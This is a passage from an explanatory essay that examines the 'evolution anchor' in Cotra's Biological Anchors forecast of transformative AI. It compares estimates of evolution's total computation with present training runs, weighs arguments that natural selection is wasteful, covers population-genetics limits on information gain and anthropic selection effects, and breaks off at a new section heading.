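Cotra gave only a 10 per cent probability that the smallest amount of computation sufficient for transformative AI is roughly the evolution anchor's estimate of 10^41 FLOP. She divided 80 per cent among five other anchors with lower estimates. The last 10 per cent covers the possibility that none of the six would be enough, in which case her forecast assumes that nobody builds transformative AI this century. She also spread the evolution anchor's estimate over a very wide range, with more of the spread below 10^41 FLOP than above it.

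Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, call the anchor a "soft upper bound". This fairly describes how Cotra uses it, since she thinks there is about a 90 per cent chance that evolution's total computation, or less, would be enough. She gives three main reasons.

Machine learning has already matched some products of evolution with far less computation. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which beat professional players of the strategy game StarCraft II, took about 10^23 FLOP to train. Together, the nervous systems in Cotra's estimate perform more computation than that every second. If training a neural network were only as efficient as natural selection, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the first animals with neurons, which were probably something like tiny jellyfish. The comparison is suggestive, but AlphaStar only plays a game that people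 designed, whereas a jellyfish has to find food, escape predators and reproduce.

Cotra's second reason is that engineers could probably avoid some of natural selection's obvious inefficiencies, such as populations far larger than a search for intelligence would need. Third, a run of 10^41 FLOP would be almost twenty orders of magnitude larger than anything affordable in 2020, and she doubts that even specialists could justify being confident that it would fail. This doubt is a reason not to rule out success, but it is only weak evidence that the run would succeed.

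The bound is soft because the search could also take more computation than Cotra estimates. She notes that her figure leaves out whatever came before true neurons, and that simulating the earliest animals' DNA might take more computation than simulating their nervous systems. Sempere adds that the animals' surroundings would have to be simulated, although he still thinks a search with as much computation as evolution would have a good chance of producing something as intelligent as people. Cotra considered lowering the anchor to reflect the ways engineers could improve on evolution, but decided against it, partly to make up for the computation she had omitted. She calls this "an easy fudge". She could understand someone giving a 25 per cent chance that even the evolution anchor is too low, but not 50 per cent or more.

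### Checking the total against sunlight

Ege Erdil estimated how much computation evolution did by asking how much the energy that reaches the Earth could have powered, rather than by counting animals and neurons.

His method relies on Landauer's principle, named after the physicist Rolf Landauer, which says that erasing a bit of information always releases some heat. The minimum is

energy per bit = k × T × ln 2,

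where T is the temperature in kelvins and k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.4 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. A colder computer can therefore erase more bits with the same energy. Ahuja and Schmidt set out Erdil's calculation in these steps:

1. The Earth has an energy budget of about 4 × 10^24 joules a year, which is roughly the sunlight it absorbs.
2. At 3 kelvins, about the temperature of deep space, erasing one bit takes at least 3 × 10^-23 joules. The budget would therefore pay for about 10^47 erasures a year.
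3. The Earth's surface is at about 300 kelvins, which removes two orders of magnitude.
4. Each FLOP probably took evolution 100 to 1,000 erasures, which removes another two or three.
5. Real physical systems do not work at Landauer's limit, which removes four or five.
6. Most of the energy is not used for evolution, which removes two or three.

These deductions reduce 10^47 to between 10^34 and 10^37 FLOP a year. Erdil settles on 10^36, and a billion years at that rate gives 10^45 FLOP.

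Cotra's figure estimates the computation that nervous systems did, while Erdil's is a generous allowance for all the information processing that sunlight could have supported, in brains or elsewhere. The great advantage of Erdil's figure is that scientists know the Earth's energy budget far better than the number of nematodes. The deductions are much less certain, with a combined range of three orders of magnitude. The calculation also leaves out the extra energy needed to simulate a natural process on a computer. Ahuja and Schmidt point out that a simulation can take more energy than the process itself used, so a planet's worth of energy might not be enough to simulate the planet.

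Ahuja and Schmidt tried to get a tighter bound by replacing Landauer's limit with the efficiency of a human being. One version divides the energy in a person's daily food by the computation the brain does in a day, and the other counts only the energy the brain uses. They then calculate how much computation all the sunlight the Earth has absorbed in a billion years could have powered at that efficiency. They argue that the result must be an overestimate, because much of the light bounces back into space or warms the air without powering any computation. The food version gives an upper bound of about 2 × 10^40 FLOP, and the brain version about 6 × 10^40. Both are slightly below Cotra's 10^41, and Ahuja and Schmidt suggest that readers who accept their method use 2 × 10^40 instead.

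These figures do not seem to follow from the method. A person uses about 100 watts, so a brain that does 10^15 FLOP/s gets about 10^13 FLOP from each joule of food. A billion years of sunlight, at Erdil's 4 × 10^24 joules a year, is 4 × 10^33 joules. At 10^13 FLOP per joule, that energy would support 4 × 10^46 FLOP, two million times the upper bound that Ahuja and Schmidt state.

Ahuja and Schmidt most likely counted one year of sunlight instead of a billion. Their best guess from the food version is 1.8 × 10^37 FLOP, about half of what one year's sunlight gives in the calculation above. Their upper bound from Landauer's limit, 6 × 10^46, is also about half of the 10^47 that Erdil gets for one year before making any deductions. They published the work as an unpolished draft and warned that it might not be fully checked.

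If this diagnosis is right, their revision does not lower the evolution anchor. When the calculation covers a billion years, it gives a bound more than five orders of magnitude above Cotra's total. Removing two or three orders of magnitude for energy that evolution never used, as Erdil does, would lower the bound to around 10^44, still a thousand times her figure.

A rough energy calculation shows that Cotra's estimate is at least physically possible. A human brain uses about 20 watts. At that efficiency, nervous systems doing 10^25 FLOP per second would use about 200 billion watts, which is less than two millionths of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. Even if worms' nerves were a thousand times less efficient than ours, there would have been plenty of energy.

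But information about energy can't settle how much computation a brain is equivalent to. Ahuja and Schmidt note that published estimates for the human brain range from 10^12 to 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s, and they call converting evolution into FLOP "very weird". The conversion depends on how much detail a simulation needs, and the rows of the neuron table differ because of the same uncertainty.

### The gap to present training runs

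The largest AI training run with a known estimate is far smaller than any of these totals. As of July 2026, Epoch AI listed that run as xAI's Grok 4, which took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Developers do not have to publish such figures, so newer models may have used more. At Cotra's rate of 10^25 FLOP per second, all the nervous systems on Earth would together take 50 seconds to do as much computation as Grok 4's training.

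Cotra's total is 2 × 10^14 times as large as this run. How long it would take to close that gap depends on which trend continues. Epoch AI finds that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. The trend in Shulman and Bostrom's paper, a tenfold improvement every 6.7 years, is for ordinary computer hardware alone. The table shows how long it would take to get from Grok 4 to each total under each trend.

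| Estimate of evolution's computation | Total | Years at fivefold a year | Years at tenfold every 6.7 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution anchor | 10^41 FLOP | 20 | 96 |
| All neurons, cheapest model | 3 × 10^41 FLOP | 21 | 99 |
| Sunlight and Landauer's limit | 10^45 FLOP | 26 | 123 |
| All neurons, costliest model | 4 × 10^51 FLOP | 36 | 167 |

If compute grows fivefold a year, a run the size of the evolution anchor would arrive in about 2046. Across the confidence interval, the wait ranges only from 18 to 24 years. Even the largest estimate, forty billion times the anchor, adds just 15 years. The date therefore depends much more on whether this growth can continue than on which estimate of evolution is correct.

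That growth cannot continue for that long. If hardware improved tenfold every 6.7 years, or about 1.4-fold a year, spending on the largest run would have to grow about 3.5-fold a year to make up the rest. If the largest run cost a billion dollars at the start, the largest run 20 years later would cost hundreds of thousands of times what the world economy now produces in a year.

Epoch AI attributes about a third of the increase in training computation since 2018 to longer training runs, and says that growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer. If longer runs kept supplying a third of the growth (measured in orders of magnitude), three-month runs would lengthen to nearly 15,000 years by the time a run reached 10^41 FLOP. Developers may also lose interest in making single runs larger. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reported that the big companies had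 invested heavily in more efficient training methods, and that evaluators had not found Grok 4 markedly better than models with smaller training runs.

Cotra also limited how far these trends could run. According to Epoch AI's summary of her model, she capped spending on a training run at 1 per cent of the largest national economy and assumed that the price of computation would level off after falling a millionfold. One per cent of a 30-trillion-dollar economy is 300 billion dollars, or 300 times the cost of a billion-dollar run. Together with the fall in prices, this would allow runs about 300 million times as large as Grok 4's, or roughly 1.5 × 10^35 FLOP, which is still almost six orders of magnitude short of the evolution anchor. Economic growth would close only a little of the gap, though Cotra also expects better algorithms to reduce the computation required.

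The slower hardware trend cannot simply continue for another century, because Landauer's limit applies to computer chips as well as to evolution. Current AI chips do roughly 10^12 FLOP per joule, so a run of 10^41 FLOP would use 10^29 joules, or about 170 million years of the world's present energy consumption. If a chip needed 100 to 1,000 erasures per FLOP, as Erdil assumed for evolution, it could become at most 300,000 to 3 million times more efficient at room temperature. The run would still use 50 to 500 years of the world's present energy consumption. Reversible computers, which avoid erasing information, could in principle use less, but nobody has built one that could do this kind of work.

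Unless computers change in some such fundamental way, a search that needs as much computation as evolution used is out of reach, whatever date a trend line gives for it. An artificial search could therefore produce human-level intelligence only if it needed far less computation than natural selection used.

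## The case that natural selection is too wasteful to be a guide

Many writers expect an artificial search to need far less computation than evolution did, because natural selection is a wasteful way to find intelligence. They treat Cotra's estimate of evolution's total computation, 10^41 FLOP, as a very loose upper bound on what engineers would need. In *Biological Anchors*, a review of Cotra's report, Alexander (2022) doubts that this total is relevant "except as an extreme upper bound". The total includes the nervous activity of every marsupial in Australia, which human intelligence presumably didn't depend on.

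Whether natural selection is wasteful depends on the goal. Selection on nematodes has produced animals that are very good at living in soil, and it is wasteful only if the goal is a human-level mind.

### Where the waste comes from

Shulman and Bostrom list several inefficiencies that they think an engineer could avoid fairly easily. Most obviously, natural selection does not favour intelligence as such. A better brain may use more energy or take longer to mature, so a cleverer animal can leave fewer offspring than a duller one. Much selection also acts on traits unrelated to intelligence. Parasites and immune systems, for example, keep evolving in response to each other without either side getting permanently ahead. And when selection for intelligence is weak, each improvement spreads slowly, which delays improvements that build on it.

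Animal breeding gives a rough idea of how much faster a more direct search could be. Suppose that in some species the correlation between intelligence and number of offspring is 0.1. A breeder who selected parents only for intelligence, and as strictly as natural selection does for offspring, would get about ten times as much improvement per generation. If the correlation were 0.001, the breeder would get about a thousand times as much. Nobody has measured these correlations over evolutionary history, but if they were in this range, selecting directly for intelligence would reduce the number of generations needed by one to three orders of magnitude.

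Natural selection also eliminates the same fatal mutations again and again. A program could record the changes that have always killed their carriers and stop trying them. This would save trials but hardly any of the computation in Cotra's total, because an embryo that dies before it has a brain adds nothing to that total.

A population can get stuck at a local optimum, a design that every small change makes worse even though a quite different design would be better. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that engineers would notice this and could get past it by allowing more random exploration or by setting a smooth series of increasingly difficult intelligence tests. There is no sensible way to put a number on this saving, because a search that stays stuck never finishes.

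The last item on their list is that natural selection makes no use of similarities between mutations. Even if a hundred mutations with similar effects have all been harmful, another like them is no less likely to occur. A program can keep records and predict which changes are worth trying. Gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, computes how a small change in each parameter would affect the error, then adjusts all the parameters to reduce it, so it does not have to find good changes by chance.

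Shulman and Bostrom found no basis for estimating how much all this would save. They write that the saving "could be 5 or 10 or 25 orders of magnitude". The table shows Cotra's total, and the highest total implied by Shulman and Bostrom's inputs, after each of these reductions.

| Saving | Starting from 10^41 FLOP | Starting from 4 × 10^51 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 5 orders of magnitude | 10^36 | 4 × 10^46 |
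| 10 orders of magnitude | 10^31 | 4 × 10^41 |
| 25 orders of magnitude | 10^16 | 4 × 10^26 |

With the largest saving and the higher total, a search for human-level intelligence would take about as much computation as Grok 4's training. With the smallest saving, it would take 10^20 times as much. The lowest figure in the table, 10^16 FLOP, is about what Cotra thinks a human brain does in ten seconds, which is hardly enough to test one candidate, let alone find it. A saving of 25 orders of magnitude is therefore believable only if evolution's total was far above 10^41. The range is too wide to support either optimism or pessimism about artificial evolution.

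### Three objections to the evolution anchor

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the risks of AI since the 1990s, rejects this whole way of estimating. He wrote it as an imaginary conversation with Moravec, Cotra's employer Open Philanthropy and some invented characters. He points out that a human brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody expects human-level AI to arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. Brains and computers use energy in such different ways that the comparison is useless. He thinks they use computation in equally different ways, and that people take the comparison of computation seriously only because they know less about it.

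Yudkowsky also argues that estimates of AI's computing needs based on evolution are predictably too high. By his account, someone on the internet calculated in about 2006 that evolution had used something like 10^43 operations, and he thought this figure absurdly large as a forecast for AI. Rerunning evolution was appealing because it required no idea of how to design a mind, so anyone who learned something about designing minds would find a method that needed less computation. He did not foresee that this method would be gradient descent, which he says has since lowered the requirement by ten orders of magnitude, from evolution's total towards the computation of one brain.

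Those ten orders of magnitude are the gap between two forecasts, since nobody has trained a human-level mind by either method and compared the compute used. Alexander reports Cotra's three estimates for training a brain-sized network by gradient descent as 10^30, 10^33 and 10^36 FLOP. The middle one is ten orders of magnitude below the other forecast, 10^43 FLOP.

The imaginary Open Philanthropy has a good reply, which concerns Cotra's forecast as a whole but applies equally to the evolution anchor. Her estimate is an informative upper bound if her method would work, but could just as well be too low if it would not. Yudkowsky admits there is "some justice" in this. He answers that biological estimates provide very little evidence about when human-level AI will arrive, and that he has separate reasons for expecting it sooner than Cotra did.

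He also doubted that the method would work. He suspected that a brain-sized version of the GPT language models would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, finds that events have mostly supported Cotra's assumptions where her contemporaries challenged them, although her dates were too late. Holden Karnofsky, then a head of Open Philanthropy, had already complained in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) that most of Yudkowsky's critique targeted assumptions about AI development that the report explicitly does not make.

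The AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn raised the objection about waste while keeping Cotra's model. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022), he cut the weight on the evolution anchor from 10 per cent to 3 per cent in his best guess, and to 5 per cent in a version closer to his personal view. He argued that gradient descent is much more efficient than evolutionary algorithms, and that engineers can skip large parts of evolution by building human knowledge into a system. His best guess moved the median date for transformative AI from about 2052 to about 2036, but he also changed several other inputs.

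Hobbhahn's cut reflects the opinion that engineers are unlikely to need as much computation as 10^41, but it leaves that figure unchanged. Ahuja and Schmidt, who collected criticisms of the anchor, recorded this criticism as lowering the estimate by an unknown amount.

*Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (Pope, 2023) gives the most concrete account of the waste. It describes evolution as two nested learning processes. The outer one is selection on genomes, which takes one step per generation, and the inner one is learning within a lifetime. Even at two updates per second, a human brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation. When an animal dies, everything it learned disappears except what others have learned from it. In most species that is very little, so the next generation starts again with slightly different genes.

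Human culture avoids part of this loss. Pope supposes that one ten-thousandth of what each generation learns passes to the next. Culture would then still advance about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution, if an update in a brain is worth at least as much as a generation of selection. He thinks a brain update is probably worth more, but he doesn't measure either.

Pope points out that AI developers put most of their computation into training one large network and keep the result. To imitate evolution, they would have to divide the same computation among millions of tiny training runs, delete each network afterwards, and keep only a small adjustment to the starting point. Pope was arguing against the idea that AI will suddenly leap ahead as humans did, but his description also explains why the evolution anchor is so large, since most of the activity it counts took place in brains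 whose learning was lost when the animal died.

That activity was not all waste, however, since an animal that learns well may leave more offspring. Krakauer (2011) argues in *Darwinian demons, evolutionary complexity, and information maximization* that physical limits on correcting errors restrict how fast information can pass from the environment into the genome, and that evolved learning overcomes this restriction. An engineer who starts with gradient descent already has a powerful learning method, whereas evolution had to find one by selection. It isn't obvious that the two methods are equally good.

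### The odds that a useful mutation spreads

Population geneticists, who study mathematically how genes spread, can measure some kinds of waste more exactly. A mutation is fixed when every member of the population carries it. J. B. S. Haldane, one of the founders of the field, showed in 1927 that if carriers of a mutation leave 1 + s times as many offspring as other individuals, a single new copy has a probability of only about 2s of becoming fixed.

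Yudkowsky (2007), in *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, considers a mutation with a fitness advantage of 3 per cent (s = 0.03). That is a large advantage for a mutation, but it has only a 6 per cent probability of reaching fixation and otherwise dies out.

A beneficial mutation is most likely to be lost in the first few generations, when it has few carriers. In a population of constant size, an ordinary gene leaves one copy in the next generation on average, and a mutation with a 3 per cent advantage leaves 1.03. If the number of copies follows a Poisson distribution, the chance that the mutation leaves none is e^-1.03, or about 36 per cent, compared with 37 per cent for a mutation with no advantage. The advantage makes almost no difference until there are enough carriers for good and bad luck to even out.

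A mutation that survives this stage takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to spread through a population of N. For a 3 per cent advantage and a population of 100,000, that is 768 generations. Yudkowsky puts the rate of copying errors at about one per 100 million DNA bases in each generation, so in a population of a million a particular error occurs about once every 100 generations. Each occurrence has a 6 per cent chance of surviving, so it takes about 17 occurrences, or 1,700 generations, to get one that does. It then takes about 900 more generations to spread. At 25 years per generation, a human population would take about 65,000 years to acquire one very useful change to a single letter of DNA.

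Adaptations whose parts depend on one another can take much longer to evolve. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, mutation B gives a 5 per cent advantage, but only to individuals that also carry mutation A. While one individual in a hundred has A, the average advantage of B is 0.05 per cent and its chance of fixation is 0.1 per cent. That chance rises to about 10 per cent once everyone has A, so in practice A has to become common before B can spread.

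Yudkowsky contrasts this with a programmer, who can design a mechanism with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon. One of his readers answered that random changes may still be worth trying if each test takes little enough computing time. That seems right within limits, since a 94 per cent failure rate hardly matters if each trial takes a microsecond but is disastrous if each trial means simulating a human childhood.

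### Limits on the information gained per generation

Haldane returned to the subject in 1957, when he calculated how many deaths it takes to replace one version of a gene with another. Suppose each organism has one copy of the gene, and let p be the share of the population with the new version. In each generation, selection removes a share s(1 − p) of the population, and p increases by s × p(1 − p). That comes to 1/p deaths for each unit by which p increases. Adding these up from the starting share p₀ until the new version has taken over gives

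total deaths = N × ln(1/p₀).

The advantage s cancels out because weaker selection kills fewer individuals per generation but takes proportionally more generations. If the new version starts at one in a million, total deaths are about 14 times the population. The total can be about twice that in organisms with two copies of each gene, and Haldane took 30 times the population as typical. A species that can lose a tenth of its members to selection each generation will then replace one gene every 300 generations.

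In 1961, the geneticist Motoo Kimura converted these deaths into an amount of information. According to *On Non-Random Mating, Adaptive Evolution, and Information Theory* (2024), he was one of the first to treat natural selection as a process that gains information about the environment. On his measure, when a gene version spreads from a share p₀ of the population to all of it, the gain is log₂(1/p₀) bits, or about 20 bits if it started at one in a million. Kimura estimated that the higher animals had accumulated about 100 million bits since the Cambrian period, some 500 million years ago.

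Other limits are lower or much higher, depending on what they measure. In *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, Worden (2022) defends a limit he first published in 1995. It is typically a small fraction of a bit per generation, even with sexual reproduction. It applies to the information expressed in a species' observable traits and depends on how strongly selection acts on them. At a tenth of a bit per generation, selection could have added at most 28,000 bits, or 3.5 kilobytes, in the 280,000 generations since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

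In a model by the physicist David MacKay, sex greatly increases the rate at which selection improves fitness. A genome is a string of G bits, and its fitness is the number of bits that are right. The population doubles in each generation and the better half survives. Without sex, fitness rises by at most about one bit per generation, because the survivors are soon nearly identical apart from new mutations. With sex, each child gets a different mixture of its parents' genes, so children's fitness varies by roughly the square root of G. Keeping the better half can add on the order of √G bits per generation, which is 10,000 for a genome of 100 million bits. Shulman and Bostrom note that this is a simple additive model, in which each correct bit helps regardless of the others.

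A more general result comes from Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*. They measure information by how far selection shifts the probabilities of different outcomes. If ψ(u) is the probability of outcome u with selection and φ(u) is its probability without selection, then

information = Σ ψ(u) log₂(ψ(u)/φ(u)),

where the sum covers all possible outcomes. If selection always fixes the same n letters of DNA and leaves the others to chance, the genome contains 2n bits. A gene that selection merely makes more common contributes less. In other words, a genome contains more information if evolution would produce much the same sequence again under the same conditions.

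The information gained in one generation provably cannot exceed k × N × C, where N is the size of the population and C is the cost of selection, which measures in bits how unequally its members reproduce. The factor k is 1 without sex, and 2 if selection acts on both parents. If the better half of the population does all the breeding, C is one bit, so the limit for a sexual population of 10,000 is 20,000 bits per generation.

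The limit rises in proportion to the population. When a single winner founds each generation, a larger population is a weak substitute for extra generations, but it may help much more when many parents breed and their genes recombine. Hledík and colleagues also find that selection gains information most efficiently when it acts weakly on many genes at once.

The table shows what each rate would allow in a billion generations. The human genome can hold at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes.

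| Limit | Bits per generation | Bits in a billion generations | Compared with the genome's capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haldane's pace, at Kimura's 20 bits per gene | 0.07 | 7 × 10^7 | about 1 per cent |
| Worden, taking a tenth of a bit | 0.1 | 10^8 | about 2 per cent |
| MacKay without sex | 1 | 10^9 | 17 per cent |
| MacKay with sex, G = 10^8 | 10,000 | 10^13 | 1,700 times |
| Hledík and colleagues, population of 10,000 | 20,000 | 2 × 10^13 | 3,300 times |

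At the first three rates, selection could not have filled the genome with useful information in the time available, but at the last two it could have done so thousands of times over. Something other than the rate must therefore limit how much useful information the genome contains. These rates are upper limits, and real populations may stay far below them. Hledík and colleagues think that much of the human sequence is to some degree random and that the genome probably contains far less than 6 billion bits.

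Even if every letter of our genome were useful, evolution would have been inefficient by this measure. Cotra's 10^41 FLOP divided by 6 billion bits is nearly 2 × 10^31 FLOP per bit. This figure overstates the inefficiency, because the same computation also produced every other animal. If ten million species had genomes with as much independent information as ours, the figure would drop to about 2 × 10^24 FLOP per bit.

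The amount of information in a solution is also a poor guide to how hard the solution is to find. A 100-bit password could take 10^30 guesses to find if wrong guesses give no clue to the right one. The limits on information show that the genetic recipe for a human brain is short, but not that an engineer could find another such recipe with little computation.

### The 25-megabyte argument

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, tried to calculate how much useful information a mammal's genome could contain. His argument went as follows:

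1. If two parents have 16 children and only two survive to breed, selection has kept one child in eight, which is 3 bits of selection.
2. Mammals manage about 1 bit per generation, and all the genes under selection have to share it.
3. Every harmful mutation eventually costs one death, however mild its effect, because a milder mutation spreads to more individuals before it kills one.
4. Copying errors affect about one DNA base in 100 million per generation, so 1 bit of selection can protect about 100 million bases from decay.
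5. Each base holds 2 bits, so the useful part of the genome can be at most 25 megabytes.

Yudkowsky then wrote a simulation to check the argument, but it did not give the result he expected. Another programmer, Wei Dai, rewrote the simulation and reported that the amount of information a population could maintain scaled with the inverse square of the mutation rate. If that held generally, the whole human genome could be meaningful.

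MacKay's model has the same relationship. A population can tolerate an error rate of about 1/G per bit without sex and about 1/√G with it. At one error per 100 million bits, a sexual population could in principle maintain 10^16 bits, more than a million times the capacity of our genome. The third step is mistaken because recombination leaves some individuals with several harmful mutations and others with few, so one death can remove many.

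Yudkowsky added a note to the post advising readers not to cite his calculation. He still thought that species gain something like one bit per generation, because nobody observes them gaining thousands. According to a summary on LessWrong, the forum that now hosts the post, evolution probably has limits on its speed and complexity, but Yudkowsky's argument may not be the right one for them.

In the comments, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson raised a different objection. If a programmer can correct only K bits of code that is partly random and partly copied from elsewhere, far more than K bits of the finished program may still do something useful. Yudkowsky accepted that this could happen in genomes too, since a copied gene can mutate until it makes a second useful protein. He replied that selection would still have to protect every useful base from copying errors, but the simulations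 had put that part of his argument in doubt.

### Replies in defence of natural selection

The mathematician Herbert Wilf and the population geneticist Warren Ewens answered the charge that evolution has not had enough time in their 2010 paper *There's Plenty of Time for Evolution*. They imagined a search for the right word of L letters, with K possible letters in each position. Guessing whole words at random would take around K^L attempts. But if selection keeps each correct letter while the others continue to change, the search takes about K × ln L rounds. For a thousand letters of DNA, that reduces about 10^602 guesses to about 28 rounds.

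The saving is so large because every round tests all the unfinished positions at once. But the model's assumptions strongly favour evolution. It assumes that each correct letter helps on its own and that selection never loses one, whereas a real mutation with a 3 per cent advantage usually disappears. It also leaves out the hundreds of generations that a successful mutation takes to spread.

This reply refutes the idea that evolution is little better than random guessing. It also weakens any estimate that adds up improvements one after another, because that method is correct only when each improvement depends on the one before. Haldane's figure of 300 generations per gene is open to the same criticism, since one death can remove many unfavourable genes at once, as John Maynard Smith and other biologists pointed out in the 1960s. But the reply does not show that natural selection is as efficient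 as gradient descent, or that much of that selection was for intelligence.

Selection can also improve the variation it works on. Mutation rates differ between lineages and can evolve. Gene duplication gives later mutations a working protein to start from, and a change to one gene that controls growth can alter bone, muscle and nerves together. Lineages whose genomes vary in useful ways may leave more descendants in the long run. Shulman and Bostrom are therefore only partly right that evolution ignores similarities between mutations. Genomes have evolved in ways that make some useful changes more likely, although no organism keeps records of failed mutations.

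An engineer who starts with random programs lacks this advantage and may need extra computation to gain it. This is close to Baum's point about the organisation of the genome. It reduces the computation we should expect to save through better-chosen mutations, but does not affect the saving from selecting directly for intelligence.

An engineer may also know that a process is wasteful without knowing how to avoid the waste. Some of the waste takes no insight to remove, since anyone can tell a program not to repeat a fatal change. But selecting for intelligence directly requires a test that measures it and that candidates cannot pass in some unintended way, and escaping a local optimum requires some idea of where the better designs are. In 2006 Yudkowsky was confident that a more efficient method than evolution existed, but by his own account he did not know what it was.

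This reply succeeds against the claim that evolution's waste shows human-level AI must require little computation or be close. It fails against the more modest claim that 10^41 FLOP is a poor central estimate, because that claim requires only that engineers avoid some of the waste. The same total is an upper bound only if a search as efficient as natural selection would at least usually succeed with that much computation, and we know of just one success, on the only planet anyone has been able to study.

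## The case that Earth's history understates the difficulty

The estimates of how much computation evolution needed to produce human intelligence all come from one planet, where it succeeded. If most planets with life produce intelligence within a few billion years, Earth's total is a fair guide to how much computation is usually needed. If only one in a trillion does, the average computation per success is about a trillion times greater, because it includes evolution on all the planets where intelligence never appeared. Earth's history alone can't show how often evolution fails, because we could only have evolved on a planet where it succeeded.

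### Why our existence proves so little

Shulman and Bostrom describe two extreme cases. Most planets with life produce intelligence under Non-hard Intelligence, but only one in 10^1000 does under Hard Intelligence. In either case, every civilisation finds that evolution produced its ancestors. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because evidence is collected only where observers evolved.

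Shulman, in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence*, compares intelligence with sonar, which bats and dolphins use to find things by their echoes. People could have evolved on a planet without sonar, so if sonar were very hard to evolve, we would not expect to find it here. But we would find intelligence here however hard it was to evolve, so the fact that both evolved on Earth doesn't show that they are about equally difficult.

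Suppose sonar evolves either on 1 per cent of planets like ours or on all of them, and the two possibilities seem equally likely beforehand. Finding sonar on Earth makes the second possibility 100 times as likely as the first. Finding intelligence on Earth may not justify any such shift. The same goes for everything else that human existence required, including the origin of life, the first nervous systems and the layout of the Solar System.

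### God's Coin Toss

Whether our existence is evidence at all depends on an unsettled question in philosophy. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), each observer should reason as if randomly selected from all the observers in their reference class, a chosen group such as humans or intelligent beings. The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) adds that, other things being equal, your existence favours hypotheses on which many observers exist.

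Shulman and Bostrom show the difference with an example. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10, and if it lands tails, he creates a thousand people, in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. Everyone knows these rules, but not how the coin landed. You are one of these people, and you see that your room number is 10 or lower. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

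Someone who uses SSA starts with even odds. If the coin landed heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms, but if it landed tails, only one person in a hundred is. Learning that they are in one of those rooms therefore makes heads 100 times as likely as tails, a probability of 100/101. Someone who uses SIA starts by favouring tails by 100 to 1, because tails would create a hundred times as many people. Learning their room number then brings the odds back to even.

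| Odds of heads to tails | SSA | SIA |
|---|---|---|
| Before you see the room number | 1 to 1 | 1 to 100 |
| After you see it | 100 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

The two assumptions lead to opposite verdicts on the argument from evolution to AI. Under SSA, with evolved intelligent beings as the reference class, every member finds that intelligence evolved on its planet, whether or not that was hard, so someone who began with even odds between Hard and Non-hard Intelligence still has even odds. Under SIA, the same person should consider Non-hard Intelligence 10^1000 times as likely, because it would produce that many times more observers like us. Shulman and Bostrom write that a user of SIA should happily bet ten billion dollars against a cent that Hard Intelligence is false, even if all other evidence made it a trillion trillion times as probable as Non-hard Intelligence.

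SIA has some everyday appeal. In another of Shulman's examples, a radio show flips a coin and calls one random listener if it lands heads, or a hundred if it lands tails. If your phone rings, tails is a hundred times as likely as heads. This reasoning works because you would have existed even if the show hadn't called you. SIA treats existing like getting the call, but it is much less clear that there was anyone beforehand who might have failed to exist.

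SIA also has the strange consequence that anyone who gives even a tiny probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must become certain that we live in one. Chalmers is nevertheless fairly sympathetic to SIA. If SIA is right, the evolutionary argument is safe from extreme bad luck but not from moderate bad luck. If intelligence evolved very quickly and reliably, more civilisations would appear early in their planets' lives and fewer would resemble ours, which took 4.5 billion years. Shulman and Bostrom say SIA still allows intelligence to be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system.

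### Octopuses, crows and elephants

Anyone who doubts the self-indication assumption (SIA) has to look for evidence that the selection effect doesn't distort. Our existence required intelligence to evolve once, in our own line of descent, but it didn't require octopuses to be clever. Convergent evolution, in which a similar ability evolves separately in different lineages, can therefore provide evidence about how hard intelligence is to evolve. Cases outside our own line count as evidence, just as the separate evolution of sonar in bats and dolphins does for sonar.

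Octopuses evolved from a wormlike ancestor they shared with us, and they have more nervous tissue for their body size than fish or reptiles. They remember, communicate visually and use tools. A crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants use tools, have some sense of number and can recognise themselves in a mirror. Shulman and Bostrom take this as evidence that it was not extremely difficult for brains of this kind to evolve from the first nervous systems. Chalmers agrees that the selection effect does not undercut the evidence from octopuses, though he doesn't think that evidence settles the matter.

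Animals such as crows may be clever in ways that can't develop further. A chess program can beat any person at chess, but engineers can't easily adapt its methods to other tasks. Crow intelligence is much more general than that, but nobody knows whether further evolution could build on it to reach the human level.

Clever animals also share ancestors, so a single piece of luck long ago could have benefited all of them. The eyes of humans, octopuses and fruit flies differ greatly, but all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which their common ancestor already had. Some obscure feature of the same ancestor's nervous system might have made large brains possible later. If that feature was extraordinarily unlikely to evolve, we could not tell this from the existence of several clever lineages.

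Finally, no other living species has human-level intelligence, which is some evidence that it is hard to evolve. The evidence is weaker because the first species to develop technology may occupy the niche and drive its closest competitors to extinction, as people may have done to the Neanderthals. Most civilisations would then be alone on their planets even if intelligence were easy to evolve.

Shulman is left with three possibilities. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily from a flatworm-like beginning, there may be a very unlikely step between crows and people, or the ancestral brain may by luck have been unusually easy to extend. An artificial search that started from simple networks of neurons could need much more computation in either of the last two cases.

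### Carter's coincidence

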